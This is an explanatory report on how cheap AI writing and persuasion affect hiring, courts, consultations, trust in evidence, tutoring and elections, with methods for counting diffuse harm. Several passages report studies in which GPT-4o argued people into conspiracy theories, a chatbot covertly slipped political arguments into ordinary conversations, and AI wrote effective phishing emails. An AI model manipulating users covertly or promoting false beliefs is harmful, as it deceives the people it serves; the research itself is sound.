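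In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote an application with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs, sent before and after the tool's launch, in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words an application shared with the job post. The tool improved tailoring most among people who had previously sent generic letters, which narrowed the differences between applicants.

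The link between tailoring a letter and getting a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, fell by 52%. The fall began within a month and was larger among employers who had hired on the site before. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and only about 17% of applications used it. The link fell by 70% for those applications and by 36% for the rest, some of which may have used ChatGPT instead. Even so, applicants who still wrote careful letters by hand benefited less from doing so.

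Employers turned to work histories. The link between a freelancer's reputation score and callbacks grew by 22%, which favours established workers over newcomers. Before ChatGPT, 71% of the freelancers applying for jobs in Galdin and Silbert's sample had never won one on the site, and a tailored letter was one of the few ways they could stand out. An able newcomer who isn't hired for a first job also doesn't get a review that might help them win later ones. Reputation is also a poor substitute for the letter, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that all the visible traits together explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

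Effort may still matter. Most people sent the AI's draft with little or no change, but the same person was more likely to get an offer from applications they spent longer editing. One standard deviation of extra editing time was associated with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in the offer rate, about two-thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted applications. The editing may not have caused all of this increase, since people may take more care over jobs that suit them.

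Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages in the five months after the tool arrived. This is compatible with the simulation, where wages and hiring changed only modestly even though the signal disappeared completely. In reality, about half of the signal's link with callbacks remained.

### Institutions that have to read what arrives

The average job in Galdin and Silbert's data drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. They estimate that employers seriously considered about 12 applications per job before and 17 after. An employer can ignore the other 46, but a court or a complaints office usually can't ignore the submissions it receives.

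*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) argues that public bodies have long relied on the effort of writing to limit submissions to a number their staff can read. AI reduces that effort, but a person still has to read each submission and decide, so each one leaves less reading time for the others. Suppose a magazine receives 100 stories a month, ten of them good, and its editor has time to read 100. If AI raises the total to 500, with 15 good ones, and the editor reads 100 at random, the editor will find only three good stories on average. *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine, received five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023 and temporarily stopped accepting them. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, recall this episode and point out that courts can't close in the same way.

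The table gives recent volumes for American federal courts and for two ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints about public bodies. The court figures are from Shah and Levy, as reported in eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). The ombudsman figures are from the European Ombudsman (2026) and, for England, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman*.

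| What people sent | Earlier volume | Recent volume | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lawsuits filed without a lawyer | About 23,000 a year, 2005–2022 | 41,490 in 2025 | 80% |
| Complaints to the European Ombudsman | 2,264 in 2024 | 3,490 in 2025 | 54% |
| Complaints about English local government | About 20,800 in 2024–25 | 27,625 in 2025–26 | 33% |

AI's role in these increases is clearest in the courts. The share of federal civil cases brought without a lawyer had stayed near 11% for two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. It rose in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is to tell a well-organised story, but hardly changed in patent or securities cases. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, the share containing AI-written text grew from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, because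 everyone got access at once, which left no comparison group. The European Ombudsman attributes part of its increase to AI tools that recommend the office to people looking for help. The English increase might instead reflect worse council services.

The new cases take up judges' time. They don't end any sooner than earlier ones, and by spring 2025 the number of documents and orders filed in their first 180 days had risen by 158%. Judges have to read complaints from people without lawyers generously, looking for a valid claim behind the technical mistakes, and only Congress can add judges. Opponents also face legal costs. One law firm found that employment suits filed without a lawyer rose by 49% in 2025 (Strom, 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*).

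But much of this may be a benefit. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes a litigant, Zhong, who speaks English as a second language and calls AI "a game changer". Another study of federal courts, *The New Pro Se*, found that drafting with AI was not associated with better results, and Shah and Levy saw little change in the quality of cases. But if the number of cases rises by 80% and the success rate stays the same, 80% more people win. The European Ombudsman's figures are less encouraging. The office opened one inquiry for every five or six complaints in 2024, but in 2025 it received 1,226 more complaints and opened only 77 more inquiries, or one for every 16 additional complaints. Either a smaller share of the new complaints merited an inquiry, or the staff couldn't keep up.

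Public consultations have a further problem, because officials read them partly to learn how strongly people feel. In June 2025 Southern California's air quality board voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments, an unusually high number according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. A Los Angeles Times investigation carried by Government Technology found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered campaigning. The agency contacted about 175 of the senders. Of the five who replied, three said they hadn't sent anything, according to Planning Magazine. Five replies are too few to show how many of the comments were fake, and the agency did not conclude that AI had written them.

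Verifying every sender's identity would solve only part of the problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a consultation in which every comment comes from a real citizen who agrees with it, but AI helped write them all. Officials used to take a long, well-argued comment as a sign that its author knew and cared about the subject. They would now misjudge public feeling even though nobody had deceived them.

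Readers can use AI too, which would save them time and effort. But the software would then help decide whose submissions get attention, and the people harmed by its mistakes may never learn of them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overloaded offices to introduce fees or more complicated forms instead. Sending a submission would then take money or effort again, but this would deter people with little money or time more than people with something trivial to say.

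### When real evidence looks like a fake

Video used to be convincing for the same reason a tailored letter was. A witness could easily film a real event, but faking one took skill and equipment. Suppose a voter puts the odds that a mayor took a bribe at 1 to 10, then sees a video of it. If such a video would appear half the time when the bribe was real and one time in a thousand when it wasn't, the odds rise to 50 to 1. If fakes become so easy to make that a video would appear one time in ten when there was no bribe, the odds rise only to 1 to 2.

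A guilty mayor can take advantage of that doubt. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a liar can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested it in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real politician's embarrassing remarks. Some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story fake and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents.

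Both versions raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations when used against written reports. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claim failed in three of four tests against video. It worked better than silence or an apology, and at least as well as a plain denial. The comparison with a plain denial matters most for judging AI's effect, because politicians could always deny things, and AI adds only the extra support they gain by talking of fakes instead.

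Video therefore risks becoming as easy to dismiss as text. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found signs of this in an experiment run in Germany in early 2024. They showed 182 people genuine footage of an American politician slurring a speech, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale.

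Much of that gap may come from the apology, which confirmed the drunkenness. Greater belief that the video was fake accounted for only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points. The sample was also small and mostly students, and few would have known the politicians. The experiment shows that people can doubt a genuine video when the person in it says it is fake, but not whether that claim would have worked better than silence or a plain denial.

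In court, the claim that a recording is fake can be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses how a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court could say that AI had cloned the voice giving an unlawful order. Such an allegation takes only a sentence to make, but proving the recording genuine may take experts and weeks of work.

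Outside court, political loyalty may matter more than evidence of forgery. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions to an AI-generated recording that appeared to show Sudan's military leader ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Most commenters distrusted it, but only about 10% of comments mentioned AI. People mainly judged the recording by who had shared it and whether it suited their politics.

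### Falling back on known sources

Neither set of experiments on the liar's dividend found that a single false claim lowered general trust in the media. Learning what AI can do has a broader effect. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) told some of 897 Canadians what AI can do and report in *Echoes of Doubt* that this made news less believable. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Is Not Believing* that realistic AI videos reduced people's confidence in authentic ones.

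People can respond by relying more on sources they already know. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with 17,199 readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Half took a quiz on spotting AI-generated pictures and got 28% of the answers right on average. The rest took an easier quiz about where pictures came from. The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation and slightly lowered their trust in every outlet, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. But they visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often than the other group over the next three days, and about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions five months later.

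Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes all news less reliable, but a trustworthy outlet can limit the damage to its own reporting. Readers trust that outlet less than before but want it more, because the reliability of other outlets has fallen further, so trust in news needn't collapse.

This remedy works best for people who already have a source they trust. About 94% of the participants subscribed to the newspaper, and among those tracked online, the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers showed no measurable change. In an extension of the model, trusted outlets can also charge higher prices. People who can't pay would be left with the sources that had deteriorated most.

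New sources face the same difficulty as new freelancers. An established newspaper can vouch for a recording with its reputation, but a bystander who films a police shooting has no such reputation. Without technical proof of where the footage came from, the bystander needs a known outlet to check and publish it.

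## How much good do cheaper teaching and persuasion do?

In the best recent trials, AI tutors raised test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a short conversation with AI has reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth. The formula for total harm subtracts these benefits and others, such as the extra donations that AI raised for Save the Children. But the gains from teaching depend on students using the AI, and many hardly use it. At one American university, students whose courses offered an AI tutor got lower grades than students whose courses didn't.

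### Three trials of AI tutors

Human tutoring is one of the most effective ways to help a struggling student, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student a year. AI could provide some of the same individual feedback for almost nothing. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested whether it does.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes kept their usual lessons, while teachers in the others built half of each week's lessons around Gemini, Google's chatbot. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

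Classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be much smaller. Google equates the gain to 1.2–1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that students there usually progress by about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. Stronger students gained most. Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, compared with about 0.06 for one who started equally far below it.

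In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in mathematics spent their daily remedial sessions on the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial sessions, which often included other practice software. Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

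The AI may have contributed little to that gain, because earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI imply a similar benefit per hour of practice. Nearly all students (96%) tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and some students asked for jokes, raps or essays.

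The programme cost about $15 per student a year, in sessions that the schools already ran, so even a small gain can be good value. If a human tutor costs $3,000 and raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, each tenth of a standard deviation costs $1,000, compared with about $20 for the software. Most of that saving probably comes from a kind of practice software that existed long before chatbots.

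Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students taught by 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI tutor to their course websites. When sections of the same course were compared, students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participated much less in online course activities. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university.

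The tutor itself can hardly have caused a drop this large. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it only once. If these users accounted for the whole drop, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to put an average student in the bottom 1%. Launching an official AI tutor might have encouraged students to rely on ChatGPT instead. With so few instructors, differences in how they taught or marked could also explain part of the result. The university's provost said, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*).

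### Does it matter whether a teacher leads?

In Sierra Leone, 69% of students used Gemini for at least the 12 hours researchers had requested. Google had expected far fewer, because voluntary use of new educational tools often stays around 5%. According to LA School Report, students in another AI tutoring programme averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and five in another, although they were supposed to do two half-hour sessions.

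How much students use a tutor matters as much as how good it is. Google estimates that students who reached 12 hours of use gained 0.38 standard deviations. If only 5% of students had reached 12 hours and the rest had gained nothing, the average gain would have been about 0.02 standard deviations instead of 0.26.

A larger trial suggests that instructors can make AI useful at universities too. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, helped instructors design AI activities for courses in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. These included practice tutors, coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers, and role-play with simulated clients. Randomly chosen classes began at once and the others waited a term. Scores rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations on exams taken without AI.

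| Trial | Role of the AI | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 8 weeks | Central activity in lessons that teachers planned | +0.26 |
| 19 universities, one term | Activities that each instructor designed | +0.26 to +0.32 |
| Tennessee, per school year | Optional help during supervised practice | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| University of Maryland, one term | Optional help on the course website | −0.37 |

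The results in the table fit the idea that AI works best when a teacher leads its use, but none of these trials randomly varied the teacher's role. Li and colleagues compared instructors' own designs with ordinary teaching, not with a standard chatbot. In Tennessee, students in supervised sessions did the practice but ignored the AI tutor, so supervision alone isn't enough. When Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, students didn't write to it noticeably more often.

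The trials also differed in what AI replaced and how the researchers measured learning. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so students there may have had more room to improve. In Tennessee, many students in the comparison group already had practice software. The Maryland trial used final grades, which depend partly on who does the marking.

In an Arizona school district, teachers chose which problems students would solve with an AI tutor called Goblins. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that half of the 6,000 students did at least two problems a week. Those students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics than similar students who did less. This doesn't show that the tutor caused the gain, because students who practised more may have been more motivated. The participation rate does suggest that teachers can get students to use an AI tutor.

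The effect may also depend on whether the AI gives students the answer. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it. A version limited to tutoring avoided the harm. At Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it.

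But unrestricted AI doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates could use ordinary AI tools while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Their scores on a test without AI rose by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that students with unrestricted access did better than students who had to read on their own first. Students in both experiments had set aside time to learn, whereas students doing homework have a reason to finish quickly.

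### Weakening and strengthening conspiracy beliefs

AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. Psychologists had often assumed that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional or social needs.

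*Just the Facts* repeated the experiment with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature at a time. The AI remained about as effective when its replies were half as long, when it aimed to inform people instead of persuading them, and when it sent a single tailored message instead of holding a conversation. Of the features tested, only evidence was essential. A well-informed human might therefore do as well, but few people know the relevant facts about every theory a stranger might bring up. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has since extended the method to antisemitic conspiracy theories.

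The same ability works in the other direction. In 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants chose a theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
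| Standard, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The standard version promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the one without safeguards. When it was told to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for the theories increased belief by about two-thirds less, but its arguments against them reduced belief almost as much as before. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for the theories.

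The AI produced large shifts in belief more often when it argued against a theory, which the averages don't show. With its safeguards removed, it moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points this way, compared with 7% when it argued for a theory. But participants found the misleading AI more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. Outside an experiment, people might therefore return more readily to a chatbot that encourages their suspicions than to one that challenges them.

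These experiments don't show whether the false beliefs would last as long as the corrections did in 2024, because the researchers corrected the AI's false claims immediately after measuring its effect, as ethical practice required. The 2024 reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted better than the shifts in political opinion in the British experiments, where about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. One possible reason is that people rarely meet a detailed new defence of a conspiracy theory in the following weeks, but they keep hearing both sides of a political issue.

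The effects on beliefs look larger than those of tutoring. According to *Just the Facts*, the 2024 experiments lowered belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, three to four times the gain from tutoring in Sierra Leone. But participants rated a single statement they had just discussed, while a mathematics test covers months of lessons. There is little evidence on how long tutoring gains last. In Tennessee, the first year of the programme had no detectable effect on scores the following autumn, but the initial effect was too small for the trial to tell whether it had faded.

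### Health messages and help against scams

Public health campaigns, like political campaigns, also have to pay to reach people, so cheaper writing helps them less than these results might suggest. Chatbot conversations may also be no more persuasive than a good leaflet. *Conversations with AI chatbots increase short-term vaccine intentions but do not outperform standard public health messaging* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied 930 parents who were hesitant to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. A three-minute chat raised their intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points out of 100 compared with no message. Official health materials did at least as well, and their effect was still detectable after 45 days, while the chatbots' effect had faded by day 15. AI would add more where no one has written good material, for example in a language with few health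 resources.

AI can also help people recognise scams. Heiding and colleagues showed that AI could write phishing emails as effective as an expert's, and they also tested whether it could detect phishing emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified well over 90% of them, including some that humans had judged harmless, with few false alarms.

The usefulness of such a detector depends on when people consult it. Suppose it catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. If it scans an inbox where one message in 1,000 is a scam, it raises about ten false alarms for every scam it catches, and people may learn to ignore it. If people ask it only about messages they already suspect, and half of those are scams, about 99% of its warnings are correct. But people who trust a scammer don't ask, and the most expensive scams build trust over weeks or months.

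### Teaching harmful skills

An AI tutor that patiently answers any question at any hour is also useful to inexperienced criminals. Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned in *ChatGPT* (2023) that someone with no prior knowledge could use a chatbot to learn about many kinds of crime, including terrorism. It noted that the information was already online, but AI made it easier to find and understand. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024) that AI makes it easier for novices to carry out effective cyberattacks. It expected the most advanced uses to remain limited to groups with expertise, good data and money. Both assessments predate today's much more capable models.

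Extremist groups may lack people who can win over recruits one at a time. A recruiter has to know the ideology, speak the target's language and keep up a conversation for weeks. AI could coach an inexperienced recruiter or hold the conversation itself. Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, discussed both propaganda and radicalisation by chatbots in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025). The conspiracy experiments make radicalisation by chatbots plausible, but becoming more inclined to believe a claim is far from joining a violent group.

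Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could remove the shortage of human workers that has limited scams and coercive influence campaigns. Whether harm then rises in proportion depends on what else is scarce. Suppose 10,000 people in a country would commit fraud if they knew how, and 1,000 of them do. If AI taught the other 9,000, there could be ten times as many fraudsters. But if only 2,000 of the 10,000 could find a bank account to move stolen money through, the number would only double.

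Harmful users also avoid the main problem that AI causes in education, which is that students who let it do their homework may not learn enough to pass the exam. Fraudsters can let AI write their emails because they don't need to learn anything from writing them. The lack of engagement that limited Khanmigo's benefits would therefore do little to limit fraud.

### Can the gains offset the losses?

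The benefits and losses mostly fall on different people. The average AI-related complaint to the FBI involved a loss of about $40,000. For the same money, a school district could give about 2,700 students a year of Khan Academy with its AI tutor. The students' progress in mathematics would not help the person who lost the money, and no market or government programme transfers any of its value to that person.

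Gains can be uneven even among students. In Sierra Leone, the strongest students gained most, so Gemini probably widened the gap between strong and weak students in the classes that used it. A country could therefore have higher average scores and more fraud victims, while its weakest students benefit little.

Both the benefits and the harms depend on reaching people, but fraud can be profitable even when very few respond, while a tutor fails if hardly any students use it. Correcting conspiracy beliefs is hard for the same reason political persuasion is, because outside an experiment believers have to be willing to read the correction.

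Harmful users may also adopt AI sooner. A fraudster can try a new model the day it comes out and keep whatever the fraud earns. A school has to choose a product, train teachers and protect students' data, and it doesn't receive the extra wages its students may earn later. The University of Maryland tested its tutor for a term before offering it to all 40,000 students, and a year later the university was still holding back. If schools take three years to adopt a useful tutor and criminals take three months, society bears almost three years of losses before the gains arrive.

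OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to carry them out. That is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether AI does more to stop scams or to help scammers. The estimate leaves out scammers who use other models or whom OpenAI hasn't noticed. Also, a potential victim usually asks about one message, while a scammer can send the result of one request to thousands of people.

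## How should harm spread across a society be counted?

Multiplying a small effect by a large audience gives only a first estimate of the harm to a society. An assessor also has to subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, ask whether any decision depends on the change, and allow for rare disasters. Even then, a total can hide who was harmed and how badly, so it shouldn't be the only measure used.

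### Effect times audience

Suppose a company wants to change how its chatbot's 100 million users view a policy. The chatbot could slip arguments into ordinary conversations. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, this shifted support by an estimated 1 percentage point. The chatbot could instead invite users to an openly persuasive conversation, which shifted support by 21 points. The table assumes that 1% of users would accept the invitation.

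| | Hidden arguments | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | 100 million | 1 million |
| Estimated shift | 1 point | 21 points |
| Answers changed | 1,000,000 | 210,000 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 million to 3.7 million | 169,000 to 249,000 |

The weaker method changes almost five times as many answers because it applies to a hundred times as many people. Open conversations would change as many if about 4.8% of users accepted.

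The effect estimate and the audience it is multiplied by must cover the same group. The 1-point estimate is an average over all users, including the 40% who never encountered the hidden arguments. Multiplying it by only the 60 million who did would adjust for the unreached users twice.

The million figure is also much less certain than the 210,000. Its interval includes zero and a shift in the wrong direction. A larger audience doesn't narrow that interval, because any error in the estimate applies to every user. The final survey had 2,566 respondents, but the researchers would have needed about 37,000 for an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point effect with a standard two-sided test.

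The more precise measure, which combined three questions, suggests that the hidden arguments had some effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation. A tenth of 21 points is about 2 points, or 2 million answers, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

Nobody knows how many of those answers would stay changed. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the initial effect was so small. In the British experiments with expert persuaders, about 15% of the effect was left after five to ten months. If the effect of the open conversations faded as much, the 210,000 would shrink to about 31,000.

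A changed survey answer also may not lead to a changed vote, because some users won't vote and a real campaign would expose users to the other side's arguments. If 60% of the people with changed answers voted, and half of those voted in line with their new answer, a million changed answers would become 300,000 changed votes.

Changes of opinion in opposite directions cancel out in an election. The chatbot in the experiment argued against each person's existing view, so it opposed a universal basic income with 903 people and supported it with 519. If a million changed answers split in the same proportion, 635,000 people would turn against the policy and 365,000 towards it, a net change of 270,000. The net change affects the result of a vote, but an assessor counting the people whose opinions were covertly altered would count the full million.

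### What AI adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six questions for estimating marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what people could already do. The paper is about open models, but its questions suit any AI system. The table applies them to an invented gang that sends 10,000 phishing emails a month, using the click rates Heiding and colleagues found for generic emails and for automated AI emails.

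| Question | Answer for this gang |
|---|---|
| What is the threat? | A few criminals without a skilled writer, who want office workers to click a link |
| How much harm would they do without AI? | 1,000 generic emails get past the filter and 12% of readers click, which gives 120 clicks |
| What defences already exist? | A filter that stops 90% of the emails |
| What does AI add? | 54% of readers click, which gives 540 clicks, so AI adds 420 |
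| How easily can defenders respond? | A filter that stops 97% cuts the total to 162 clicks, 42 more than before AI |
| What is uncertain? | Each click rate comes from about 25 people, and the filter rates are invented |

Counting every click on the AI-written emails would give 540, but AI added only 420 clicks at first, and 42 after the firms improved their filters. The total should also include the cost of the better filters. If the firms would have bought them anyway, the gang would have got only 36 clicks without AI, so AI would have added 126 rather than 42. If the gang would otherwise have hired an expert, whose email also had a click rate of 54%, AI would have added no clicks, though it would have saved the gang money.

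The same subtraction applies to political campaigns. Chen and colleagues estimate that $1 million persuades about 13,500 voters through a chatbot and 10,000 through adverts, so AI adds about 3,500. If their estimate for adverts is too low, AI may add nothing.

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse, including Musser's cost analysis, and found the risk assessment incomplete in six. Those six may still be correct, but none could show by itself that open models had made society less safe. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made easy for non-experts to produce on an ordinary laptop. Both judgements depend on what models could do then.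 Their framework also leaves out benefits and harms no one has thought of yet.

### When a small change decides an election

Each fraud loss adds to the total harm, but a changed vote affects who governs only if the race is close. If one voter in 200 switches from one party to the other, the margin changes by one percentage point. According to Inside Elections' *The 7,309-Vote Election*, six of the 435 races for the US House of Representatives in 2024 had margins below one point. Another 32 had margins of one to five points, and 30 had margins of five to ten.

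A shift of 0.5% of voters towards one party in every district could therefore have changed the result in about six seats at most. The actual number would have been lower, because the favoured party had already won some of those seats. If it had won half, three results would have changed. In 2024, Democrats were three seats short of a House majority. They lost the three closest Republican seats by a combined 7,309 votes, so 3,657 people in those districts could have given them control of the House by voting Democratic instead of Republican.

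In 2026 the same shift could have changed who won some seats, but not which party controlled the House. Democrats had won at least 259 seats by early December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*), so they would have had to lose 42 of them to lose their majority. In Minnesota's 1st district, which was still undecided, the Democrat led by 324 votes before a recount.

Most contests are not close. Ballotpedia's *Margin of victory analysis for the 2024 state legislative elections* gives an average margin of 27.3% in contested races, and only 47 of 5,807 seats had margins of 0.5% or less. Very small electorates can produce the narrowest results. Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) reports that four members of New Hampshire's House won by one vote in the 2026 election.

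An effect smaller than the typical winning margin still shouldn't be counted as zero. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (Mulligan and Hunter, 2001) covers 16,577 House elections from 1898 to 1992. The median margin was 22%, but margins below about four points were spread roughly evenly, so a race was about as likely to end within half a point as between half a point and one point. The expected number of changed seats therefore falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters moved. If moving 0.5% of voters changes three seats, moving 0.05% changes 0.3 of a seat on average, or about one seat every three elections.

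American presidential elections are more often close, because the result can depend on one state. *The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College* (Geruso and Spears, 2020) estimates how often a small number of votes in a single state would decide the presidency. The last column of the table assumes that an operation favours one candidate, who is equally likely to be ahead or behind.

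| Change in the margin in the decisive state | Chance that the election is that close | Chance of changing the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 150 votes | Just under 0.1% | Just under 0.05% |
| 7,500 votes | Over 2.5% | Over 1.25% |
| 75,000 votes | About 17% | About 8% |

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign on Meta could win a policy at most about 57,000 lasting supporters nationwide, or 1,140 per state if they were spread equally across the 50 states. If all of these people also switched candidates, which is doubtful, each state's margin would change by about 2,300 votes. That would have been enough to reverse the 2000 election, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida, but margins that small are rare.

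*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) explains why such small chances still count. A single vote in a large, evenly divided state had perhaps a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election, but the result affected 200 million Americans. If the better candidate would benefit each of them by $50 on average, one vote for that candidate has an expected value of $100. Deceiving 1,000 of that candidate's supporters into staying home would then do about $100,000 of expected harm, even though it would almost certainly not change the result. Parfit adds that nuclear engineers would clearly be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that a component causes a catastrophe, because reactors have many components and run for many days.

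Multiplying an average effect by the chance of a close result may still overstate the harm. Outside groups spent $234 million on the ten closest House races of 2024, so voters there had already heard a lot from both sides. An extra message probably moved them less than it would have moved voters elsewhere. But a close result can also make deception more harmful, even when the deception changes no votes. Geruso and Spears cite research linking narrow margins to lower confidence in elections, and a false story about stolen ballots is more plausible when a few hundred ballots could have changed the result.

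### One shared cause or many separate ones

Two situations can have the same average harm but very different worst years. Suppose one society has 1,000 separate chatbots with 100,000 users each, and another has a single chatbot with 100 million users. In both, each chatbot has a 1% chance of seriously misleading all its users in any given year.

| | 1,000 separate chatbots | One shared chatbot |
|---|---|---|
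| Average number of victims per year | 1 million | 1 million |
| Victims in a typical year | 400,000 to 1.7 million | None |
| Chance of more than 2 million victims in a year | Under 0.2% | 1% |
| Victims in a very bad year | About 2 million | 100 million |

If each victim adds the same amount of harm, the two situations are equally bad on average. But the shared chatbot is worse if a society can repair only a limited amount of damage each year. Suppose journalists, courts and support services can help 2 million victims a year. With separate chatbots, they could almost always help everyone. With the shared chatbot, they would have no victims to help in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year they would leave 98 million people without help, an average of 980,000 a year.

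In an election, the direction of the errors matters too. If each of the 1,000 chatbots shifted its users by 1 point towards a randomly chosen side, most of the shifts would cancel, leaving a typical net change of about 32,000 answers. One shared chatbot that shifted everyone by 1 point would change a million answers in the same direction.

Real votes show how much shared causes matter. A typical House race in Mulligan and Hunter's data had about 106,000 voters. If each had tossed a coin, the margin would nearly always have been below 0.7%. The actual median margin was 22%, presumably because voters in the same district have a lot in common and respond to the same candidates and events.

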